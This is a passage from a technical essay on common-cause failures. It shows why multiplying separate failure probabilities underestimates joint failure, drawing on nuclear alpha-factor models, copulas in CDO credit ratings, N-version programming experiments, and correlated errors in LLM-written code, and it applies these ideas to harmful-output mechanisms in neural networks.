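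They also convert events between groups of different sizes. Degonish lists a 2013 event in which two of a plant's four diesel generators failed after starting. A plant with only two generators might have had any two of those four. Of the six possible pairs, one contains both failed generators and four contain only one, so the event counts as 1/6 of a double failure and 2/3 of a single failure.

Using failures in a small group to estimate failures in a larger one takes more guesswork. The current data include only one common-cause event in which diesel generators failed to start. In 2009, an inadequate procedure disabled both generators at a plant that had two. To estimate how the same cause would have affected a group of eight, analysts give each of the other six a 50% chance of failing. The event then counts as 0.5⁶, or 0.016, of an eightfold failure. Before 2003, the recommended chance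 was 85%, which would have made the count 0.38, or 24 times as much.

Finally, analysts combine the counts with a prior, a starting estimate based on many types of equipment. The current prior for pairs has an average α₂ of about 2%, and carries about as much weight as 23 failure events would. For diesel generators failing to start, there were 153 independent failures and one common-cause event, so the estimate becomes

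(0.47 + 1) / (22.9 + 153.4 + 1) = 0.0083.

### What the US record contains

The table gives Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates for pairs of components, based on events between 2006 and 2020. The last column gives the range that they calculate has a 90% probability of containing the true α₂.

| Component and failure | Independent failures | Common-cause events | Average α₂ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
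| Diesel generator fails to start | 153 | 1 | 0.83% | 0.09–2.2% |
| Diesel generator fails to take its load and run | 182 | 2 | 0.56% | 0.007–2.0% |
| Diesel generator fails to keep running | 182 | 3 | 1.4% | 0.22–3.3% |
| 480-volt circuit breaker fails to open | 14 | 0 | 1.3% | 0.004–5.0% |
| Containment vacuum breaker fails to open | 6 | 0 | 1.6% | 0.005–6.3% |

Vacuum breakers, valves that relieve pressure differences inside the reactor's containment, had only six failures, none of them common-cause. Their estimate is still twice that for generators failing to start, because with so few failures it comes almost entirely from the prior.

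For two generators, the resulting correction to the product is modest. Degonish puts the probability that a generator fails to start at 0.00222. If failures were independent, the probability that both fail to start would be 4.9 × 10^-6. He estimates that common causes add 1.9 × 10^-5, which makes the total about five times the product. For the other two kinds of failure in the table, his figures give totals of about two and nine times the product.

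The gap grows quickly with the number of generators. If we combine Degonish's probability that a generator fails to start with the ratios from Ma and Kvarfordt, the product is too low by a factor of about 550 for three generators and 110,000 for four. The evidence for these factors is much weaker, because no plant reported three or four generators failing to start together, so the estimates depend on the prior and on the 50% rule.

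The data also show how pessimistic a single β can be. If one of eight generators fails after starting, the estimated chance that the cause also stops at least one other is 1.0%. The estimated chance that it stops all eight is 0.013%, or 76 times lower. With Degonish's probability of 0.00118 for this kind of failure, the single β gives 1.2 × 10^-5 for all eight, and the alpha factor gives 1.6 × 10^-7. The product of the eight probabilities is far lower than either, at about 4 × 10^-24.

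The alpha factor's extra detail is unreliable, however. The 0.013% is the mean of a very wide distribution, whose median is about a hundredth as large and whose 90% range runs from about 10^-15 to 0.08%. Ma and Kvarfordt include groups of up to eight for every component mainly for convenience, even though plants may not have groups that large.

Recorded common-cause events are also becoming rarer. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 164 events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, a tenfold drop in the annual rate. They warn that estimation will become harder and may need a new method. As plants get better at preventing common-cause failures, analysts have fewer events for estimating how likely the remaining failures are.

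### Sorting failures by cause

An alpha factor averages over causes that behave very differently. The industry objected to this when the NRC used alpha factors to judge how serious an incident had been. If a pump had failed because of humidity, for example, the calculation still included the chance that a design error would disable the other pump.

The causal alpha-factor model, which researchers discussed at a conference in July 2026, has separate ratios for five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. For cause i, α₂,ᵢ is the fraction of failure events from that cause in which two components fail, and γᵢ is the fraction of all failure events that have that cause. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the multiple Greek letter model.) The overall ratio is the weighted average

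α₂ = γ₁α₂,₁ + γ₂α₂,₂ + … + γ₅α₂,₅.

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues report an overall α₂ of 1.1%, but 3.5% for environmental causes, 1.9% for human causes and 1.5% for design causes. Learning that one pump failed from an environmental cause therefore roughly triples the estimated chance that its partner failed too.

Extreme environmental conditions have the largest effect. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, count 21 common-cause events of this kind from 2006 to 2020, compared with about 64 independent failures, and give an α₂ of 22%, about ten times the average for all causes. They argue that analysts shouldn't use a ratio for such failures. Debris that blocks a plant's cooling water intake is an identifiable event that makes several failures likely at once, so an analyst can estimate how often it happens and how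 it affects the equipment. The calculation is then the same as for the commuters' railway breakdowns.

Causes are hard to assign, though. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from the NRC's instructions, in which a steam leak makes a room humid, a control cabinet that maintenance staff had sealed badly becomes damp, and the pump it controls fails. The database allows only one cause per failure, usually the most immediate one. Wishart and colleagues also found events whose common-cause record listed a different cause from the records of the individual failures.

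Dividing a small number of events among five causes leaves very little data for each. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning the upper end of the range is more than 20 times the median, and for 5% of them the factor is above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for a judgement where needed. Ma and colleagues also prefer ratios that start from a separate prior for each type of component, such as pumps or valves, and say no further research on the causal version is planned.

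### Applying the models to neural networks

The formulas in these models are not specific to machinery, so they also apply to the mechanisms in a neural network, but the parameter values used for machinery may not.

An engineer with only six recorded failures of a vacuum breaker can draw on decades of experience with other equipment. No comparable record exists for mechanisms in a model, so there is no generic β to use. The nuclear figures are a poor substitute because they vary widely even within nuclear plants. Ma and Kvarfordt put α₂ at 15% for the moving screens that filter debris from cooling water when the cause is extreme environmental stress, which is 18 times the figure for diesel generators failing to start. Their ratios also describe equipment whose designers and operators were trying to prevent common-cause failures, whereas developers don't normally train a model to keep the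 mechanisms behind a harmful output from being active at the same time.

Redundant generators are also nearly interchangeable, so an analyst can use one probability for any two failing, another for any three, and so on. The neurons in Jacob Hilton's imagined model respond to different details of a newspaper article, and some may be much more closely linked than others. Without interchangeability, each combination of mechanisms needs its own probability, and twenty mechanisms have more than a million combinations.

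Researchers can, unlike nuclear engineers, run a model on millions of inputs and count how often its mechanisms are active together. They could estimate a β for a pair of fairly common mechanisms directly from these counts. But they would face the same problem as the engineers when extending the result to a larger group. Suppose they see two of the twenty features active together and assume that the same cause activates each of the other eighteen with probability 0.5. The chance that it activates all eighteen is about 4 in a million. With 0.85, the older nuclear figure, the chance is about 5%, or 14,000 times higher.

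A measured β also applies only to the inputs on which researchers measured it. If the hidden condition in the running example became ten times as common, its share of each mechanism's activations would rise from 9% to 50%. Nuclear analysts have seen smaller changes, such as a fall in the prior for α₂ from 4% to 2% between two overlapping data periods.

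## Tail dependence and the record of credit defaults

Banks and rating agencies need to know how likely it is that many borrowers will default together. Like nuclear engineers, they have far more records of single failures than of joint ones, but they have usually expressed the link between borrowers as a correlation instead of a beta factor. A correlation describes how two quantities vary together over their whole range, so it may be a poor guide to how often both are extreme at once.

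Much of the argument about tail dependence in credit defaults concerns collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the payments in slices. Defaults reduce payments to the lowest slice first and the senior slice last. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, describe a typical senior slice that loses nothing until a fifth of the pool has defaulted. Its risk is therefore the joint probability of many defaults. If 100 loans each have a 5% chance of defaulting, the probability that 20 or more default is about 1 in 10 million if they are independent, but 5% if they always default together. Each loan is equally risky in both cases, so whether the senior slice deserves the top rating, AAA, depends only on how strongly the defaults are linked.

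### The Gaussian copula step by step

A copula is a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution. Haugh sets out Sklar's theorem of 1959, which shows that every joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)),

where F and G are the marginal distribution functions of X and Y. Independence corresponds to the copula C(u, v) = uv. Anyone who multiplies marginal probabilities has therefore chosen a copula, perhaps without realising it.

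In 2000 David Li proposed using copulas to model when borrowers default, with the Gaussian copula as his example. By the end of 2004 all three main rating agencies had adopted it, according to Donnelly and Embrechts. In the one-factor version, a single shared factor links all the borrowers:

1. Give each borrower i a score, X_i = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) ε_i. The factor Z is common to everyone and ε_i belongs to that borrower alone. All of them are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so any two scores have correlation ρ.
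2. Choose a threshold h that a score exceeds with probability p, the borrower's marginal probability of default. The borrower defaults if its score exceeds h. (Credit analysts usually put defaults at the low end, which gives the same answer.)
3. Fix the common factor at some value z. Defaults are now independent, and each has probability p(z) = Φ((√ρ z − h) / √(1 − ρ)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.
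4. Multiply these probabilities for each z, then average over all values of z:

P(all n default) = ∫ p(z)ⁿ φ(z) dz,

where φ is the Gaussian density. This is the procedure that gave the right answer for the commuters, with a continuous factor in place of normal days and breakdown days.

In the running example, a mechanism is active when its score exceeds the threshold h. Each is active on 1 input in 1,000, so h is 3.09. With ρ = 0.3, the probability that all three are active is 7.9 × 10^-7, or about 790 times the product of their separate probabilities. On a typical input, with z = 0, each mechanism is active with probability 0.0001. When z is 3.5, that rises to 8%. More than half of the cases in which all three are active come from the roughly 1 input in 4,300 on which z is above 3.5.

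The 0.3 is a correlation between scores. The correlation between the mechanisms' simply being active or inactive is only 0.014.

### Dependence that survives in the tail

The coefficient of upper tail dependence is

λ = the limit, as q approaches 1, of P(Y is above its q-quantile, given that X is above its q-quantile).

If λ is 0.2, Y exceeds a given level at least roughly a fifth of the times that X does, no matter how extreme the level is.

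For a Gaussian copula λ is zero whenever the correlation is below 1. Suppose X has reached some high value x. Y then has a Gaussian distribution with mean ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), so to reach x as well it must land

x √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))

standard deviations above its mean. That distance grows in proportion to x, and the probability of covering it shrinks to nothing.

The Student-t copula behaves differently. Haugh's recipe for simulating it starts with correlated Gaussian scores and divides all of them by the same random number, √(ξ/ν), where ξ follows a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When the divisor happens to be small, every score becomes large at once. The divisor is a common cause, and it varies more when ν is low. In this case a high value of X suggests that the divisor was small, so the spread of Y grows along with x and the distance Y has to cover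 levels off. The coefficient is

λ = 2 t_(ν+1)( −√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)) ),

where t_(ν+1) is the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.3 and ν = 4, this is 2 × t₅(−1.64), or about 0.16. Even with ρ = 0, it is 0.076. Two scores can be uncorrelated and still be extreme together about 1 time in 13 that either one is.

For the running example, the t copula's threshold is 7.17. Averaging the Gaussian triple probability over the random divisor gives 5.7 × 10^-5. This is 57,000 times the product of the separate probabilities and 72 times the Gaussian copula's result, with the same marginals and ρ. On 2.5 billion messages a day, the Gaussian copula implies about 2,000 harmful outputs and the t copula about 143,000, compared with 182,000 under the hidden condition.

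The table shows how often a second mechanism is active when the first one is, with ρ = 0.3 for both copulas.

| Each mechanism active on | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 1% | 5.6% | 19% |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 1 input in a million | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 16% |

Under the Gaussian copula, multiplying probabilities remains unsafe for rare events, even though the tail dependence coefficient is zero. Statisticians call variables with a coefficient of zero "asymptotically independent", and Donnelly and Embrechts write that extreme events under this copula appear to occur independently. But the Gaussian column falls towards zero much more slowly than the independent column. For mechanisms active on 1 input in 100, the Gaussian figure is nearly six times the independent one. For those active on 1 in a million, it is about 310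 times.

To compare two copulas, Donnelly and Embrechts simulated 5,000 points from each of two distributions with identical Gaussian marginals and a correlation of about 0.7. One had a Gaussian copula and the other a Gumbel copula with a tail coefficient of 0.59. Both variables were more than two standard deviations above average 43 times under the Gaussian copula and 70 times under the Gumbel. Beyond three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5.

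### How the highly rated slices performed

*Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) reports that a CDO typically has to show little or no loss at a confidence level such as 99% to receive a AAA rating. The modelled probability of a serious loss to the AAA slices should therefore have been 1% or less.

*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reports on CDOs whose pools consisted of slices of other securities, mostly backed by mortgages. An "event of default" occurred in about 30% of those issued in 2005, over 40% of those from the first half of 2006 and over 70% of those from the second half. Such an event typically means that the pool's value has fallen below the face value of the slices originally rated AAA. This can happen without a missed payment on those slices, so dividing 70% by 1% would not measure the model's error.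 Still, a AAA rating was supposed to mean that a fall of that size was very unlikely. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses on these CDOs at $290 billion.

The AAA slices of the underlying mortgage securities mostly survived, though rating agencies downgraded many of them. The worst failures were in securities that banks made by pooling the riskier slices of many mortgage securities and dividing the pool into slices again.

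To rate these second-level pools, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities of the same type, and Moody's used a similar figure. Hardly any such securities had ever defaulted, so the correlation was hard to estimate. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that 0.3 partly reflected the agency's earlier practice with corporate debt. The figure looked cautious, because an analysis of losses on pools of US mortgages from 1995 to 2002 had found an average correlation of 0.06. US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide in those years, or at any time since the Great Depression.

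Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency, out of curiosity, simulated defaults among the mortgages themselves, passed the losses up to the slices, and recorded how often the slices defaulted together. The correlation was about 0.8. Each mortgage security already pooled many borrowers, so most of their individual bad luck had averaged out, leaving mainly the risk they shared, such as falling house prices. A second round of pooling couldn't remove that shared risk. The specialists weren't responsible for rating these CDOs, considered their method simplistic, and never wrote it up.

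### Copula, inputs or incentives

A 2009 article in Wired called the Gaussian copula "the formula that killed Wall Street". Donnelly and Embrechts agree that the model was too simple, and think many companies would have avoided AAA slices if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel or t copula. But they reject the idea that mathematics caused the crisis, and say its misuse was at most a partial cause.

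They also say that some people did see the problem coming. Embrechts had pointed out the missing tail dependence in a talk in New York in March 1999, and Li discussed using copulas for CDOs with him in the coffee break. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti say in *Credit Models and the Crisis* (2009) that they published criticisms in 2006. One was that the market used a single number for all 7,750 pairwise correlations in a pool of 125 companies. Another was that this number had to change from slice to slice to match market prices, although all the slices depended on the same pool. When they fitted models that could match every slice at once, the distribution of losses had extra peaks far out in the tail, where large groups of companies default together. A hidden condition like the one in the running example would produce a similar peak.

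Market prices are imperfect evidence about tails, though. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, confirm that traders always needed a higher correlation for the safest slice than for those in the middle. One interviewee gave the mundane explanation that the return the model implied on the safest slice was too small for any investor to bother with the paperwork, so the actual return had to be higher.

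MacKenzie and Spears also explain why banks kept a model that their own specialists disliked. Traders at different banks used it to communicate, risk controllers used it to check positions, and it affected when a trader could book a profit and so earn a bonus. The rating agencies had incentives too, because the issuers of CDOs paid their fees. An interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made the riskier mortgage CDOs uneconomic. MacKenzie doubts that fees are the whole explanation, because the agencies did examine the underlying companies when they rated CDOs built from corporate CDOs. A single department handled both levels of those corporate CDOs, whereas separate groups handled mortgage securities and the CDOs built from them.

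Others put more weight on the loans. Barnett-Hart (2009), in *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, examined 735 CDOs and attributed their poor performance mainly to low-quality assets from 2006 and 2007. Brigo and colleagues say that for mortgage CDOs the data were a bigger problem than the models, and mention a mortgage pool in which more than 2% of the properties were of unknown type.

The running example shows that a wrong correlation can cause as large an error as a wrong copula. Keeping the Gaussian copula but raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the triple probability from 7.9 × 10^-7 to 1.3 × 10^-4, a factor of about 170. Switching to the t copula with ρ at 0.3 increases it by a factor of 72. The specialists who arrived at 0.8 also used a Gaussian copula. The failure of these CDOs is therefore good evidence that people underestimated dependence, but weak evidence that zero tail dependence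 was the reason. The marginal probabilities were also wrong, because lending standards had fallen.

### Do known factors explain why defaults cluster?

The third step of the one-factor model assumes that defaults are independent once the common factor is fixed. Many credit models make the same assumption about a set of observed factors. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested it in *Common Failings* on 2,770 US companies, 495 of which defaulted between 1979 and 2004. They estimated each company's risk of default from four measurements: how far its assets exceeded its debts (relative to the volatility of those assets), its recent stock return, the overall stock market return, and the interest rate on three-month government debt.

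They then divided the 25 years into periods of unequal length, each just long enough for the estimated risks to add up to the same expected number of defaults. If defaults are independent given the four measurements, the number in each period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For periods with about 8 expected defaults, the variance was 14.9. For periods with about 10, the busiest quarter of the periods averaged 16.1 defaults, compared with 13.7 in simulations that assumed independence. Das and colleagues rejected the combined hypothesis that the estimated risks were right and that defaults were conditionally independent. They still rejected it after adding the growth of industrial production as a fifth measurement.

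The remaining clustering was modest, and a Gaussian copula correlation of 0.01 to 0.04 beyond the measured factors was enough to reproduce it. An earlier study that didn't remove the effect of such factors had found a correlation of 0.14 to 0.20. In the running example, a remaining correlation of 0.04 would raise the triple probability to 3.6 times the product.

Two later studies questioned even this remainder. *Correlation in corporate defaults* (Lando and Nielsen, 2010) used nearly the same defaults but different explanatory variables, and the tests no longer rejected the hypothesis. Nielsen's summary of that work in *Essays on Correlation Modelling* (2011) says that the original variables did lead to rejection on the new data, so the extra variables account for the change. In *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, Kramer and Löffler (2010) noticed that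 more than half of defaults fell around the 1st or 15th of the month, when many bonds have interest payments due. After they allowed for this and estimated each month's risks only from data available at the time, most of the tests no longer rejected independence.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of independence, however. Lando and Nielsen point out that the tests have little power to detect some kinds of dependence. For example, if one company's default damages another's finances, the damage appears in the second company's measurements, and the test treats it as already explained. Lando and Nielsen looked for this kind of contagion separately and found no evidence of it.

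Duffie and colleagues added to their default model an unobserved factor that raises or lowers every company's risk. They inferred its level from whether defaults were arriving faster or slower than the measured variables predicted. For the 1,813 companies active at the start of 1998, their model gave a 5% chance of more than 216 defaults in five years. The actual number was 195, close to the model's 91st percentile. Without the unobserved factor, the model would have given a negligible probability to that many defaults. They found that conventional estimates of losses at the high confidence levels banks use were too low by a factor of about ten.

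These researchers all accept that defaults cluster, and none proposes multiplying the companies' overall default probabilities. They disagree about whether any dependence remains after an analyst includes the right variables. Lando and Nielsen's result gives little reassurance to forecasters, who have to choose the variables before seeing the defaults.

### From borrowers to mechanisms

A correlation measured in ordinary conditions does not determine how often extremes coincide, whether among borrowers or among a model's mechanisms. Researchers who fit a Gaussian distribution to a model's activations set the tail coefficient to zero before they have looked at any extreme inputs. Pooling may also have the same effect in models as it did in mortgage securities. If each mechanism combines many weak signals from the text, the noise in those signals may average out and leave mostly what the mechanisms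 share.

The comparison is also weaker because Sklar's theorem gives a unique copula only when the marginal distributions are continuous. For mechanisms that are simply on or off, many copulas fit equally well, and the tail coefficient has no meaning until researchers measure how strongly each mechanism is active. The correlation of 0.3 and the 4 degrees of freedom used here are illustrative and don't come from any model.

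Credit analysts also have only one economic history to learn from, with few recessions in it. Testing a model on 100,000 inputs would usually show which of the two copulas fits better, because two mechanisms from the running example would be active together on about 1.5 of those inputs under the Gaussian copula and 17 under the t copula. Borrowers and lenders also react to ratings. Banks that could sell their loans had less reason to check them, which made the loans worse. A model's mechanisms don't react to an estimate of their joint probability, unless developers train the model to make that estimate smaller.

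## Experiments with independently written programs

Researchers can study how software fails under controlled conditions by asking many people to write the same program separately, running every version on the same inputs, and counting how often two or more versions fail together. Nuclear engineers and credit analysts have to work with failures that happened outside experiments, so they can keep disagreeing about the causes.

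In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and a majority vote decides the output. If each version is fairly reliable and the versions fail independently, the vote will rarely be wrong. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used another pair for signalling.

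### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) recruited 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program for the same imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. These were different for each program, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistake from all of them.

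Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure. Six programs never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures per program, or 7 in every 10,000 inputs.

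If the programs have failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ and fail independently, the probabilities that none fails, that exactly one fails, and that two or more fail on the same input are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

With the observed failure rates, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of coincident failures in a million inputs at 127. The actual number was 1,255. Knight and Leveson measured the gap in standard deviations:

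z = (K − nP₂₊) / √(nP₂₊(1 − P₂₊)),

where n is the number of inputs and K the number of coincident failures. A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. They got 100.51.

Assuming that the programs fail independently underestimates the number of coincident failures by a factor of ten overall, and by much more for failures of three or more programs, which make up over half of the total. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, but with the same failure rates, independence predicts only 0.45 such inputs, about 1,500 times fewer. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. If failures were independent, the chance of even one such input in a million would be less than one in a trillion.

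The dependence was also very uneven. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them, although independence predicts only 0.3 shared failures. Another California program failed 260 times, but never on an input where a Virginia program failed.

Some of these coincidences happened because students made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They blamed gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had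 helped to debug.

Voting still helped. The average three-program system failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, roughly 18 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently at the published rates, the system would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had co-proposed N-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA rejected the experiment. They described the programs as casual classroom work, the 200 acceptance tests as far too few, and the problem as too small to allow real diversity. In their own experiment, six teams had written flight-control software in six languages, and the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

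In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than any UCLA program with a published failure rate. They added that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. Many of the faults behind the coincident failures looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs.

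The most persuasive evidence in the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group examined 20 programs developed by methods close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because these were student programs of a few hundred lines. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they tested.

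### Why programmers who never meet fail together

Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, had already published an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined drawing a program at random from all those that developers might write to a given specification. The probability that such a program fails on input x is θ(x), which later writers call the difficulty function.

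Suppose two developers work without any contact. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and one developer's mistakes have no influence on the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two failure rates, and Var(θ) is how much that product underestimates the probability that both programs fail. A variance can't be negative, so on average the product is never too high, and it is correct only if every input is equally hard.

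For example, suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hard and makes a tenth of all programs fail, while any other input defeats only 6 programs in 10,000. Then

E[θ] = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.0007

E[θ²] = 0.001 × 0.1² + 0.999 × 0.0006² ≈ 1.04 × 10^-5.

The average failure rate matches the 1986 experiment. Squaring it gives a predicted joint failure rate of 4.9 × 10^-7 for two programs, but they fail together 21 times as often. Three programs fail together about 2,900 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict. As with the hidden condition in the running example, the hard inputs cause only 14% of each program's failures but almost all the joint failures (97% for two programs).

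Knight and Leveson's 1986 data look similar. Their counts imply that the average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, about 26 times as often as squaring the average failure rate would predict.

More reliable programs do not necessarily fail more independently. If every program handled all inputs correctly except for the same one in a million, on which half of the programs failed, a program would have a failure rate of 5 × 10^-7. But two programs would fail together with probability 2.5 × 10^-7, a million times the product of their failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee point out more generally that dependence comes from how much θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, varies across inputs, not from how large θ is.

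They also calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to bring the failure probability below 10^-9 if the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. The vote would need five versions if failures were independent, but seventeen under a distribution of θ that they considered reasonable, though they had no data to base it on. Adding versions makes a correct majority less likely on inputs that more than half of all programs fail on.

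The formula describes an average over all the pairs of programs that developers might write. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and the product of their failure rates then overestimates how often they fail together.

### Deliberately different methods

Developers can try to do better than chance by making the teams work differently, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each method its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B,

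P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose inputs come in two equally common kinds. Method A produces programs that fail on 12 in 10,000 inputs of the first kind and 2 in 10,000 of the second, and for method B the rates are reversed. Both methods have an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000, and multiplying these averages gives 4.9 × 10^-7. But a program from method A and one from method B fail together with probability 0.0012 × 0.0002 = 2.4 × 10^-7 on either kind of input, about half the product of the averages. Two programs from method A would fail together with probability 7.4 × 10^-7.

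Negative covariance is possible in practice, but there is little evidence for it. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the 1986 data and a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors. They describe the negative case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Even if the covariance is positive, two different methods will on average do at least as well as one method used twice, provided that the methods are equally reliable and that failures would be equally dependent if either method were used twice.

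Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure how dependent the programs' failures are on one another. Measurement works for programs that fail about once in a thousand inputs, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. Their objection applies equally to catastrophic model outputs.

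### Programs written by language models

Large experiments of this kind were rare, partly because hiring 27 programmers is expensive. Language models have made such experiments cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code largely by themselves (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, using 23 models and three languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

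Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. About three-quarters of that expected number comes from a single bad program with 10,469 failures, which makes the overall ratio of observed to expected, 3.7, look reassuringly low. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 2.7.

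The number 419 also turns up in the results for Python and for Rust. The published counts imply that 18 programs, written by different agents in all three languages, failed on the same 419 inputs. The product of their failure rates is about 10^-59, but all 18 failed together on 4 inputs in 10,000. (Choosing these 18 after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but there are only about 7 trillion ways to choose 18 programs out of 48, far too few to explain it.)

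The cause was a geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. A mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the possible trios, 68% never failed, while any trio that included at least two of the 18 programs failed on all 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming is useful, and they are right about average reliability. But multiplying the programs' individual failure probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk for nearly a third of the trios.

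This work still covered only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, using twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. It excluded problems that were nearly always or hardly ever solved, as well as solutions that failed basic checks. If two programs independently fail F₁ and F₂ of a problem's T tests, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more than that, and on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 71.8% did.

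This baseline treats all tests of one type as equally hard, so differences in difficulty count as dependence. It is the right comparison for predicting joint failures, because Eckhardt and Lee identified such differences as the source of the error. It would be flawed as a test of whether models copy one another's mistakes.

Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have produced. That share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. Nogueira and colleagues inspected failing programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same root cause.

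### Models that give the same wrong answer

Models also make related errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the answers 349 models gave to 12,032 others. Each question in the first set had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. When two of the tested models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

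These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, and measure how often the two wrong answers match. They don't show how often both models are wrong on the same question. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common might agree more often than random guessing would produce.

Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring a joint probability by simulating hiring. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, an applicant would get no interview with probability 0.75^20, or 0.3%. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got none. Part of the agreement between rankings is legitimate, because a weak application should rank low with every firm, but multiplying the rejection rates would still have underestimated the probability of getting no interview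 by a factor of about 60.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' failures differed more from one another. Both results can be true because the first concerns which wrong answer a model gives, while the second concerns which tests a program fails. Together, they leave it unclear whether failures will become more or less independent as models improve.

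### From programs to mechanisms

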